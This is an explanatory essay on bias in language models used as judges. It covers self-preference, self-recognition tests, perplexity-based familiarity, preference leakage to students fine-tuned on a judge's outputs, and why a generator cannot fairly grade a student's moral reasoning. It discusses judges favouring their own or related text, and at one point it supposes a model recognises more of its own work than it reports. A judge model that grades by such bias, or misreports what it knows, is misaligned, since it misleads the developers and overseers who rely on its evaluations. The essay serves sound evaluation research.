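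The ten models had to say whether they had written each text. They averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, but always answering "no" would have scored 90%, because only a tenth of the texts were a model's own. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, while guessing would have scored 10%. GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the long texts, but 97.7% of the answers named one of them, and GPT-4.1 always named itself.

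The yes-or-no results partly reflect how readily a model claims a text. GPT-5 almost never did, and one explanation it gave was that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts it read. A low rate of claiming texts can't explain the near-chance results when the models had to name an author. Bai and colleagues found that the models often associated high-quality text with GPT and Claude, which may have distorted those results. Here too, a model's guess about who wrote a text seems to follow from its assessment of the text.

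Models also find it harder to recognise their own writing when they see a single text instead of a pair. Panickssery and colleagues saw recognition drop for all three of their models when they showed one summary at a time. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on single texts. Their average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%, where guessing gives about 50%. Yet the models' internal activations differed between their own texts and those of others. Zhou and colleagues compared these activations with labelled examples and then steered the model toward the indicated answer, which raised the averages to 83%, 66% and 88%. Qwen3 8B reached 99.5% when the other texts were by people but only 66% when they were by Llama 3.1 8B.

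So a model that fails to identify a text's author when asked may still carry information about authorship, and that information could affect its grades. But Zhou and colleagues needed labeled examples to extract the information, and they didn't test whether models use it when grading.

The recognition hypothesis does not easily explain GPT-5's results. GPT-5 almost never said that it had written its own prose in Bai and colleagues' test, but it had by far the largest self-preference on code in the rubric study, where it also saw one answer at a time. It may behave differently on code and prose, and it may recognise more of its own work than it reports. Still, a judge can evidently favour its own work without saying that it wrote it.

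### Perplexity and familiarity

The familiarity hypothesis doesn't require the judge to know who wrote anything. It needs a measure of how predictable a text is to the judge, and the usual one is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_J(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $P_J$ is the probability the judge gives to each token of the answer $y$, given the question $x$ and the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose an answer about the dying father consists of three tokens, "Tell him gently", and the judge gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of 64 is 4, and so the perplexity is 4. On average, the judge was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words each time. If each token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. A model writes by choosing tokens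 it considers likely, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the hypothesis on 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. They first measured self-preference in eight judges. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The bias score is the difference between these two rates. GPT-4 scored 0.520, the highest of the eight, whereas a judge that ignores authorship would score about 0.

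Wataoka and colleagues then sorted the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six that could be tested did so more strongly than people did. To separate the two hypotheses, the researchers split the pairs by whether one of the answers was the judge's own. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is essentially a preference for low-perplexity text, and that a judge's own text benefits only because it is familiar.

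That conclusion rests on weak models. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, so their test leaves out the judge with the strongest bias. The other six judges are early open models such as Vicuna and Koala, and three of them underrated their own answers. They also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which favored low perplexity more than people did, but the data contained no human verdicts on those models' own answers.

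### Newer evidence on familiarity

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (*Who Judges Matters*, 2026) used somewhat newer models, and their judges never graded their own text. The models came from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

To separate favouritism from quality, the study compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with the other three judges' support for those same answers. Comparing the Yi judge's support for Yi with its support for other families would have made it look unbiased, because Yi wrote the weakest answers. Every family got more support from its own judge than from the others, with the difference ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaging 6.7. Controlling for people's verdicts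 on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the effect.

Same-family answers were also much more predictable to the judge, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Awuni and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a judge's support for an answer from family, quality, length and other features. Belonging to the judge's family raised the odds of support by about 35%. When they added the judge's log-probabilities to the regression, the increase shrank to about 12%, a 61% drop in the underlying coefficient.

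Familiarity is therefore associated with most of the family preference in this experiment, but some preference remains. Awuni and colleagues caution that the drop is descriptive and doesn't show that familiarity causes the preference. The remaining preference may partly reflect familiarity they didn't capture, because they measured log-probabilities only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

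Pombal and colleagues found less support for familiarity. Using nine open judges, they recalculated their self-preference ratio for outputs of similar perplexity. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be 1 (no self-preference) when a judge's own outputs and the others are equally predictable to it. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on code, though only 1.03 on medical advice. The other three quarters are uninformative because few of a judge's own outputs have such high perplexity. The lowest quarter also covers a wide range of perplexity, so a judge's own programs may still have been more predictable than the others in it.

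Splitting the outputs by recognition made a larger difference. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it claimed and 0.72 for those it didn't. Judges may favour programs they recognise, but they may also claim the programs they believe are correct, which are the ones they pass. On medical advice, which is closer to moral advice, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. The only effect there was that judges were harsher on their own answers when they didn't recognise them.

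The ratio also rose with the length of the judge's own output. Across all twelve judges, it went from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of programs to 5.32 for the longest, and from 0.96 to 1.10 for medical advice. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate, which would allow any kind of bias to have more effect.

The evidence doesn't establish a single cause. Familiarity is the better-supported explanation when judges compare open-ended answers, as the developer's judge does. Recognition is better supported on code and on questions with a right answer, but nobody has ruled out that judges in those tests identify answers as their own because they agree with them.

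### Predictions for a student

In Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues' simple model of a judge, an answer gets a bonus only if the judge wrote it. A student's answer would then get no bonus, so self-preference wouldn't affect the developer's comparison of the student with the base model. The recognition hypothesis predicts the same result as long as the judge can distinguish its student's text from its own. If it can't, the student gets the bonus by mistake, mainly on answers that the judge would identify as its own.

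Under the familiarity hypothesis, the more closely a student imitates the generator, the more predictable the generator should find its text, and the larger the bonus it should give when acting as judge. Suppose the generator's perplexity is 2 on its own answers, 2.5 on the student's and 4 on the base model's, and suppose the bonus, in log-odds, equals the difference in log-perplexity. If all three models' answers were equally good, the student would beat the base model 62% of the time but the generator only 44% of the time. The bias would therefore inflate the evidence that training improved the student and weaken any evidence that the student surpassed the generator.

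Awuni and colleagues' results fit this prediction better than the strict form of recognition, since their judges gave extra support to answers they hadn't written. But those answers came from models in the judge's own family. The developer's student resembles the judge only through its training data, so its text may be less familiar to the judge than a family member's.

If agreement drives the preference, the student would gain on dilemmas where it has adopted the generator's verdict and the base model hasn't. For example, it might tell the nurse to report the error because the generator's training answers favored disclosure. It would gain nothing where it and the base model reach the same verdict for the same reasons, however much its prose resembles the generator's. If familiarity drives the preference, the student would gain on those dilemmas too, so the developer can compare the two explanations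 by scoring those dilemmas separately.

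## How the preference carries over to a fine-tuned student

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a judge will favor a model that learned from the judge's own writing. Li and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B judge their six students, which they made by training Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B separately on each judge's writing.

Their definition of preference leakage compares two judges grading the same student. One judge, $J$, is related to the generator. The other, $J'$, is unrelated to it but just as able. Leakage occurs when

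$$E\left[S_J(y \mid x)\right] > E\left[S_{J'}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $y$ is the student's answer to the prompt $x$, $S$ is the score a judge gives it, and $E$ is the average over prompts and answers. Both judges read the same answers, so the student's quality is the same on both sides. The extra credit has to come from something else, and Li and colleagues expect it to come from features such as style, format and wording that the student picked up from the generator. The difficulty is finding a $J'$ that is equally able and equally strict. Pairwise comparison solves half of that problem, since a strict judge can't mark both answers down.

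### The preference leakage score

Li and colleagues paired students that had the same base model but different generators, such as GPT-4o's Mistral student and Gemini's Mistral student. Both answered the 500 difficult questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 open-ended requests in AlpacaEval 2.0, and the generators judged the answers. The preference leakage score measures how much more generously each judge treats its own student than the other judge does:

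$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_A(a)-\bar W(a)}{\bar W(a)} + \frac{W_B(b)-\bar W(b)}{\bar W(b)}\right).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the students of generators $A$ and $B$, $W_A(a)$ is the share of comparisons that judge $A$ awards to $a$, and $\bar W(a)$ is the average of $W_A(a)$ and $W_B(a)$.

If a student wins 60% of its comparisons when its own generator judges and 40% when the other generator does, the average is 50%. The student's term is the fraction by which 60% exceeds that average, which is a fifth, or 20%. If there are no ties, the other student also wins 60% with its own generator as judge and 40% with the other, so the score, which is the average of the two terms, is 20%. In the actual comparison of the two Mistral students on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins and Gemini gave that student 36.8%. The two terms are 19.9% and 16.9%, so the score is 18.4%.

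| Generators and judges | Arena-Hard, Mistral students | Arena-Hard, Qwen students | AlpacaEval, Mistral students | AlpacaEval, Qwen students | Average, Mistral students | Average, Qwen students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 37.1% | 18.4% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.3% | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% |

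Four of the six pairs of students show a clear effect. In a bootstrap test on the Arena-Hard questions, the same four scores were significantly above zero, although the score for the Mistral students of Llama and Gemini was 7.4%, compared with 13.1% in the main results. The size of the effect is less certain. When Li and colleagues reworded the judges' prompt, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard but fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. The effect also appeared in Chinese, where Qwen3 8B students had an average score of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

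Arena-Hard usually gives higher scores than AlpacaEval, which Li and colleagues suggest is because its questions are harder or of a different mix. Ties also raise its scores. Arena-Hard allows ties and AlpacaEval doesn't, and the formula counts a tie as a win for neither student, so the same disagreement between judges is divided by a smaller average win rate. For the first pair of Mistral students, GPT-4o called 34.6% of the comparisons a tie and Gemini called 39.8%. If each tie counts as half a win, the score for that pair drops from 28.7% to 17.7%, about the same as on AlpacaEval. The score for the matching Qwen pair drops from 37.1% to 25.6%.

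A score of 20% is large enough to mislead the developer. If both judges are equally biased, each raises its own student's win rate by about 10 percentage points. If her judge did the same for a student that was no better than the base model, the student would win about 180 of the 300 dilemmas. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times, so she would conclude from a significance test that the training had worked. This is an extrapolation, because Li and colleagues didn't compare any student with its own base model.

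### What the score can't tell

The score measures disagreement between two judges and doesn't show how often either student deserved to win. If the judges give the first student win rates of 60% and 40%, the score is 20% regardless of which judge is more accurate. The students may be equally good, with each judge overrating its own student by 10 points. But if the first student really deserves to win 60% of the time, its generator is right and the other judge is off by 20 points.

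The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama are ambiguous for the same reason. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Llama's in 61.6% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 60.3% when Llama judged. Perhaps neither judge favored its own student. But the score would have been just as low if both judges had overrated GPT-4o's student by 10 points, because the score cancels out any bias the judges share.

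Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether other pairs behave the same way. The leakage score for Llama and Claude was −3.5% with Mistral students and 0.9% with Qwen students. The scores were 10.4% and 11.7% for GPT-4o and Claude, and 11.8% and 14.8% for Gemini and Claude. Llama therefore shows little leakage except when paired with Gemini. Li and colleagues suggest that some generators have a more distinctive style or format, which gives their students more to pick up.

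Human verdicts can separate bias from quality. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority verdict on each. GPT-4o's student beat Gemini's 53% of the time according to the annotators, 58.4% according to GPT-4o and 40.2% according to Gemini. Measured against the annotators' verdicts, GPT-4o overrated its own student by about 5 percentage points and Gemini overrated its own by about 13. With only 100 questions, the 5-point difference could easily be chance, but the 13-point difference probably isn't.

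Gemini's preference for its own student seems even stronger in the comparison with Llama's student, where it gave its own student 82.9% of the wins and the annotators gave it 64%, but most of that difference may have nothing to do with leakage. Gemini also gave GPT-4o's student 76.2% of the wins against Llama's, compared with 62% from the annotators, though neither student was its own. Gemini apparently rated Llama's student lower than people did in both comparisons. Llama also rated its own student lower than people did in the comparison with GPT-4o's student, giving it 27.9% of the wins where the annotators gave it 38%.

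The human verdicts are evidence of leakage in Gemini, weaker evidence of it in GPT-4o, and no evidence of it in Llama. This finding is weaker than the table of scores suggests, but it comes from the better measurement. The developer can't correct her student's win rate by subtracting a typical amount of leakage, because the amount depends on the generator. She would need human labels to measure it for her own.

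### How closely the judge and generator must be related

A developer who knows about the problem might use a different judge from the same company. Li and colleagues distinguish three relationships between a judge and a generator: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family. To save money, they tested these relationships only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

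| Relation between judge and generator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator is the judge's student, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator is the judge's student, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The rows on descent add one more generation of models. GPT-4o taught a Mistral student, that student wrote answers, and a fresh Mistral model was trained on them. Gemini did the same with another line of Mistral models. The final models were never trained on text written by GPT-4o or Gemini, yet their scores were nearly as high as those of the direct students. The preference also persisted when the prompts changed, so it did not depend on particular memorized answers. However, the intermediate and final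 students both started from Mistral 7B, which may have made the transfer easier.

The developer therefore can't avoid the problem by checking which model wrote her data. If she buys 30,000 answers from a vendor whose model was trained on GPT-4o's outputs, and then uses GPT-4o as the judge, she has much the same conflict as if GPT-4o had written them. Most companies don't disclose what their models were trained on, so she may not be able to find out.

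Judges from the generator's family showed less bias. In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the leakage score fell to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it fell to 2.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the second drop to differences in architecture and training data. But the older judges are also weaker, and weak judges make more random errors, which push every win rate toward 50% and shrink the score. Part of the drop from 8.9% to 2.8% may therefore be noise, and a low leakage score alone doesn't make an old model from the generator's family a good judge.

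### Training method, data and student size

Li and colleagues also varied how the students learned, again with Mistral, GPT-4o and Gemini. Supervised fine-tuning on the generator's answers gave the score of 23.6% already reported. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the student to make the better of two answers to a prompt more probable relative to the other, gave 5.2%. In this case the generator only picked the better answer. When the student had no training and only saw four of the generator's answers in its prompt, the score was −2.7%.

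The low DPO score is surprising at first, because a student that learns from a judge's verdicts learns what the judge prefers and would be expected to please it more than a student that only copied its prose. The score suggests that the judges responded mostly to how the text was written. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the DPO students had first been fine-tuned on data that Li and colleagues describe as human-written, and DPO may have changed them less.

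Training on verdicts can also affect which questions a student refuses to answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Qwen and Llama students learned by reinforcement from judges' verdicts on factual questions. They then tended to refuse to answer new questions when the judge would have rejected their answer. To check that the judge was responsible, the experimenters trained some students on a copy of a Mistral judge's verdicts and others on a scrambled copy. The tendency was stronger by 0.32 with the true copy, mostly because of the Llama students (0.50). For the Qwen students, the difference was 0.13, with an interval that just included zero. A student trained this way may share its judge's errors even if it writes nothing like the judge, and the leakage score wouldn't measure that.

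To test how much of the generator's text is needed to produce the bias, Li and colleagues replaced part of the 30,000 answers with answers from humans or from a mixture of other models, leaving the generator's share at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The score rose with the share, and they found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared. Mixing in other data therefore reduces the bias, but the developer would have to replace most of her generator's answers to remove most of it.

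Smaller students showed slightly more leakage. The average score fell from 26.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 student to 23.4% for the 8-billion version, and from 31.8% for the smallest Qwen3 student (0.6 billion) to 25.6% for the largest (14 billion). In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 3-billion student scored highest, at 35.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model can learn only features that recur constantly, such as format, whereas a larger one also learns some of the substance. That would be a disadvantage for the developer, who wants a small model. But these differences are smaller than the 10-point change from rewording the judges' prompt, so they are weak evidence for any explanation.

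### Judges don't recognize their students

The recognition hypothesis could still explain leakage if judges misidentified their students' text as their own or correctly identified it as their students'. Li and colleagues tested the second possibility by showing each judge an answer and asking whether it came from a model trained on data the judge had produced. In another version, the judge had to pick its student's answer from a pair.

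| Judge | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so none of the judges could pick out their own students' answers. Gemini is the most informative case because it favored its own student more clearly than the other judges did, yet picked out its students' answers less than half the time.

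Llama's 29.8% is too far below 50% to be guessing. It evidently distinguished the answers but usually misattributed them. It may have picked the answer it preferred, as other models seem to do when asked about authorship, since it usually favored the other generators' students over its own.

The students' texts differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small classifier, on 80% of the answers and had it sort the rest by student. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three students. All the students had answered the same questions, so the classifier must have used differences in style, format or content rather than topic. Those differences came from the training data, which was the only thing that varied between students with the same base model.

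The judges thus favored text that resembled their own without being able to identify its source. This fits the familiarity hypothesis well, as does the finding that the score for GPT-4o and Gemini roughly halved when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. But Li and colleagues didn't test the hypothesis directly by measuring how predictable the students' answers were to the judges. The recognition question was also odd, because a model doesn't remember the datasets it has written and would have to work out how its own student might write. A judge could fail at that and still be influenced by an answer's resemblance to its own prose without reporting it.

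The developer therefore can't check for leakage by asking the judge which answer is her student's. If it responds that it can't identify the answer, that is probably true, but its verdict may still be biased.

Other work confirms that students take on recognizable features of the models that generated their training data. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), a small Llama model saw one answer by a large Qwen model and one by a small Qwen model and had to say which was the large model's. Among cases where it gave the same verdict in both orders, its accuracy fell from 65.8% to 58.1% after the small Qwen model had trained on the large one's answers. The two Qwen models were related from the start, so training had less difference to remove than it would in the developer's case. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced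 Bias* (2026) cites a study by Wadhwa and colleagues in which students' outputs often revealed which model had taught them.

How much a student picks up may depend heavily on which model generated its training data. The LessWrong forum post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes a model that called itself GPT in 45.5% of samples after fine-tuning on human-written answers and in 70.5% after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's. It called itself Claude in 2.8% of samples after the human-written answers and in more than half after answers by two versions of Claude Sonnet. Answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little such effect. What a model calls itself is different from how a judge grades it, but these results are a reason not to assume that GPT-4o's figures hold for a newer GPT.

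### Subjective questions

The developer's questions have no answer key, so it matters to her whether leakage is worse on such questions. Li and colleagues calculated the score for each type of test question. It was 7.7% for mathematics, between 16% and 18% for business, daily life and science, 21.0% for writing, and 31.4% for programming. They conclude that leakage is worse on subjective questions, which have more than one acceptable answer.

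The low figure for mathematics supports that conclusion. When one student gets the answer right and the other doesn't, style can have little effect on the grade. The rest of the ranking gives weaker support, because programming would have to count as more subjective than writing or daily life. Advice to the nurse or to the dying man's son would probably fall under daily life, at 17.2%, which is more than twice the figure for mathematics but in the middle of the range.

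Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the judges' written explanations by the qualities they mentioned. The score was lowest for completeness (27.9%) and highest for "fairness and responsibility" (32.4%), which covers whether advice is responsible and considers risks and consequences. That category is the closest thing in the study to moral reasoning. But all nine categories lie within 5 points of each other, and a judge's explanation may not give the real reason for its verdict. There is only weak evidence that moral judgments leak more than other subjective judgments, and none that they leak less.

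This passage in the paper ends with the opposite claim, that leakage is more significant for objective questions. That claim contradicts both the data and the sentences before it, and is almost certainly a mistake.

### The Vicuna comparison

If a judge inflates its student's grades, the student should rank higher on a leaderboard that uses that judge than on one based on human votes. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of about 40 models that appear on both AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 is the judge, and LMArena, where people vote. The GPT-4 preview ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. The three Vicuna models, which learned from the output of GPT models, ranked 1.33 places higher on average.

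Li and colleagues infer that preference leakage affects real leaderboards even more than a judge's preference for its own answers does, but their data can't support that. The three models used to measure leakage gained four places in total, and the one model used to measure self-preference gained one, so the average gains differ by only a third of a place. There is also no comparison with unrelated models, which may move by a place or two between the leaderboards for other reasons. The sample is small because, as Li and colleagues explain, few pairs of student and generator are publicly documented. The comparison illustrates how leakage could affect a public ranking, but the controlled experiments are much better evidence that leakage exists.

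### Newer models

All the generators and judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating the experiments on current models. DeShong and colleagues were building a coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback. The team fine-tuned Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them, then collected the resulting models' feedback on 200 new scenarios. Judges including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored each answer on seven qualities.

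If Claude favors text that resembles its own, its scores should rise relative to GPT's as a student is trained on more of Claude's data. DeShong and colleagues found no consistent rise. Claude's lead over GPT on correctness grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student, on a scale from 0 to 1, but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Across the 14 combinations of student and quality, Claude's scores relative to GPT's changed significantly in the predicted direction in three and in the opposite direction in six. No quality changed as predicted for both students. Gemma 4, which is unrelated to Claude, also gave both fully trained students higher marks for correctness than Claude did, which is further evidence against strong leakage.

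This is some evidence that leakage is weaker in newer models, but the test could easily have missed it:

- The judge was a newer version of the generator. Even among the 2024 models, judges from the generator's own series showed less than half the leakage of the generator itself.
- The smallest training set may already have been enough to pass on Claude's style, in which case more data would add little. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4's grade for a LLaMA model double after about 3,000 conversations.
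- Every judge had Claude's own feedback as the reference for correctness and completeness. GPT was therefore also rewarding answers that resembled Claude's, which would hide any extra preference on Claude's part.
- GPT-6.1 Sol was unusually strict on several qualities, and DeShong and colleagues call it an imperfect control.

Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment, which used students of rival generators and each generator as a judge, on models from 2025 or 2026. Many researchers treat preference leakage as established and design their evaluations to avoid it. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) excludes the teacher's and student's model families from its panel of three judges. It also avoids grading against the teacher's answers, because that would reward mimicry. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*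 (2026) uses one judge to train models that rank texts and a different one to evaluate them. Under the second judge, a student scored 0.771 on a measure of ranking quality, while its teacher scored 0.577. This suggests that a student can surpass its teacher in a narrow task, though the paper acknowledges that the two judges share much of their background.

*CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, has a simpler rule, which bars any judge from the same vendor as the model being graded. This may not be enough for the developer. If her student started from a Qwen base model and learned from GPT-4o's answers, she could exclude every Qwen judge and still let GPT-4o grade it.

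## Why the generator is a circular judge of moral improvement

Suppose the developer could strip every trace of her generator's style from the answers. The generator would still have its moral views, and the student would still have learned them. That is enough to make the grade circular, even if the generator has no taste for its own prose:

1. The student learns its verdicts from the generator's answers, and some of those verdicts are wrong.
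2. The generator grades answers by the same moral views that produced those verdicts.
3. So where the generator is wrong, it tends to reward a student for repeating the mistake and to mark down a student that corrects it.
4. Its grade therefore partly measures agreement with itself, and a higher grade isn't enough to show better moral reasoning.

Agreement with the generator would be a good measure of moral reasoning if the generator never made a moral mistake, but then no student could reason better than it does. A developer who hopes her student has surpassed the generator is therefore assuming that the generator makes mistakes.

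### A worked example with 100 dilemmas

In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no dilemmas, such as whether a nurse should report her friend's error, an outside standard settles each answer. The generator acts as judge and marks an answer right if and only if it matches the generator's own verdict. By the outside standard, the generator is wrong on 20 dilemmas. The base model is right on 70 and agrees with the generator on 80. Student A has copied all of the generator's verdicts. Student B has copied all but 10, each of which corrects one of the generator's errors.

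| Model | Right by the outside standard | Right according to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 80 |
| Student A | 80 | 100 |
| Student B | 90 | 90 |
| A flawless student | 100 | 80 |

The base model disagrees with the generator on 20 dilemmas and is wrong on 15 of them. Student A switches to the generator's verdict on all 20, which corrects 15 answers and makes 5 right answers wrong. The real gain is 10 points, but the generator counts all 20 changes as improvements and reports a gain of 20. Student B really improves on Student A by 10 points, but the generator reports a loss of 10. The generator also gives a student that answers every dilemma correctly the same grade as the base model.

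The generator also scores its own answers at 100 by this method. No student can score higher, so the method can't show that a student reasons better than the generator.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general version of the reversal. Suppose the questions have two possible answers and every model under test is right wherever the judge is right. If the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, a model with true accuracy $a$ receives the grade

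$$\text{grade} = 1 + a_J - a,$$

where $a_J$ is the judge's accuracy. The grade falls as $a$ rises, so the judge ranks the models in exactly the wrong order. With $a_J = 0.8$, Student B's 0.9 earns a grade of 0.9 and the flawless student's 1.0 earns 0.8. The base model escapes the reversal only because it is wrong on some dilemmas that the generator gets right.

High agreement with the truth doesn't prevent this. In the example, 80% of the generator's marks are correct for every model in the table, but its grades range from 20 points too high (Student A) to 20 points too low (the flawless student). Dorner and colleagues show that these are the largest errors possible at 80% agreement. By the same reasoning, a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time, as GPT-4 did on general questions, could misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction.

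Real models show a milder form of the pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, using one model at a time as the judge and its answers as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

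Some students, like Student B, learn only from the generator and are still right where it is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on answers from models of 1 to 3 billion. Averaged over 15 language tasks, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their teachers' 79.2%. On questions that the teacher got wrong but that the student could have learned to answer from correct data, the student was right 71.9% of the time. These students were larger than their teachers, whereas the developer's is smaller, so she should expect fewer corrections. But the premise that students learn the generator's errors describes only a tendency, and the exceptions are the improvements she wants to detect.

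### When the judge can be persuaded

The example is too strict in assuming that a judge never prefers an answer it wouldn't have given. A judge that would have told the nurse to stay silent might still choose an answer that argues well for reporting the error.

Let $s$ be the probability that the judge sides with its own view when that view is wrong. Students A and B give different verdicts on 10 dilemmas, and on all 10 Student A has the generator's mistake. If only these dilemmas separate the two students, B's expected lead is

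$$10(1-s) - 10s = 10(1-2s).$$

The judge ranks B above A only if $s$ is below one half, and even then it understates the improvement. With $s = 0.3$, B wins 7 of the disputed dilemmas and loses 3, so its measured lead is 4 when its real lead is 10.

B could easily lose this lead. The students agree on the other 90 dilemmas, so the judge has to choose by wording or thoroughness. If it slightly prefers A's prose because A resembles the generator more closely, and splits those dilemmas 47 to 43, B's lead is gone. Even without that preference, with $s = 0.35$ and 10 disputed dilemmas, B would fail to come out ahead by chance about a quarter of the time. The developer has 300 dilemmas, of which about 30 would be disputed, and this would reduce the risk to roughly one in fifteen.

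Persuasion corrects more of the error in the comparison between the base model and Student A. Suppose the judge sides with its own view 90% of the time when it is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. Of the 20 dilemmas on which these two differ, A would win about 15 on average (13.5 of the 15 it should win and 1.75 of the 5 it should lose). Its lead would be 10.5, close to the real lead of 10. A persuadable judge could therefore be fairly accurate about whether the training helped at all, but still judge poorly whether the student has surpassed the generator.

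Whether real judges fall below one half depends on the task. Roytburg and colleagues found that, on questions about long passages, three judges voted for their own wrong answer over a right one with an average probability of 30.0% (Qwen2.5 7B), 33.5% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 35.3% (Llama 4 Scout). All three would rank Student B above Student A. On MMLU, six of the eleven judges were above 50%, and Qwen2.5 32B was highest at 67.6%. At that rate, Student A would win about 7 of the 10 disputed dilemmas.

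But Student A's answers are not the judge's own, so part of that 67.6% may not apply to them. When Roytburg and colleagues substituted another model's wrong answer, Qwen2.5 32B still voted for it 50.5% of the time. The rate for a student is probably between these figures, depending on how much its text resembles the generator's. The whole range is above the threshold for this judge, though only just at the lower end.

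These numbers may not hold for moral questions, since they vary widely even for one model across factual and practical tasks. Qwen2.5 32B voted for its own worse answer 15.3% of the time on code, 22.3% on open-ended requests, 49.1% on mathematics and 67.6% on MMLU. Some of that variation may be noise, since the mathematics figure comes from only 24 cases. A judge answering questions about a passage can also reread the passage, while the nurse's dilemma offers nothing comparable to check. There is some reason to expect a high rate from the developer's judge, because she chose the strongest model she could afford, and Mahbub and Feng found that stronger judges are more likely to favor their own wrong answers.

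### Why a judge without self-preference can still be circular

The substitution control showed that most of what researchers had measured as self-preference also appears when the judge compares two other models' answers. The developer might conclude that her judge doesn't favor its own answers, and that she can therefore trust its verdict on the student.

A moral error that the generator shares with its student distorts its grades no matter who wrote the answer. If the generator judges that the nurse may stay silent as long as the patient recovers, it may prefer that advice by the same margin whether it comes from itself, Student A or an unrelated model. It then shows no extra preference for its own text, but it still ranks Student B lower for telling the nurse to report the error.

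Yes-or-no dilemmas make this especially clear. Each has only one wrong verdict, so any substitute for the generator's wrong answer must give the same verdict. The control therefore removes the effect of the judge's preference for that verdict and leaves only its preference for its own wording and reasons. This is the right way to measure self-preference, but the comparison between Students A and B depends on the judge's whole vote, including its preference for the verdict.

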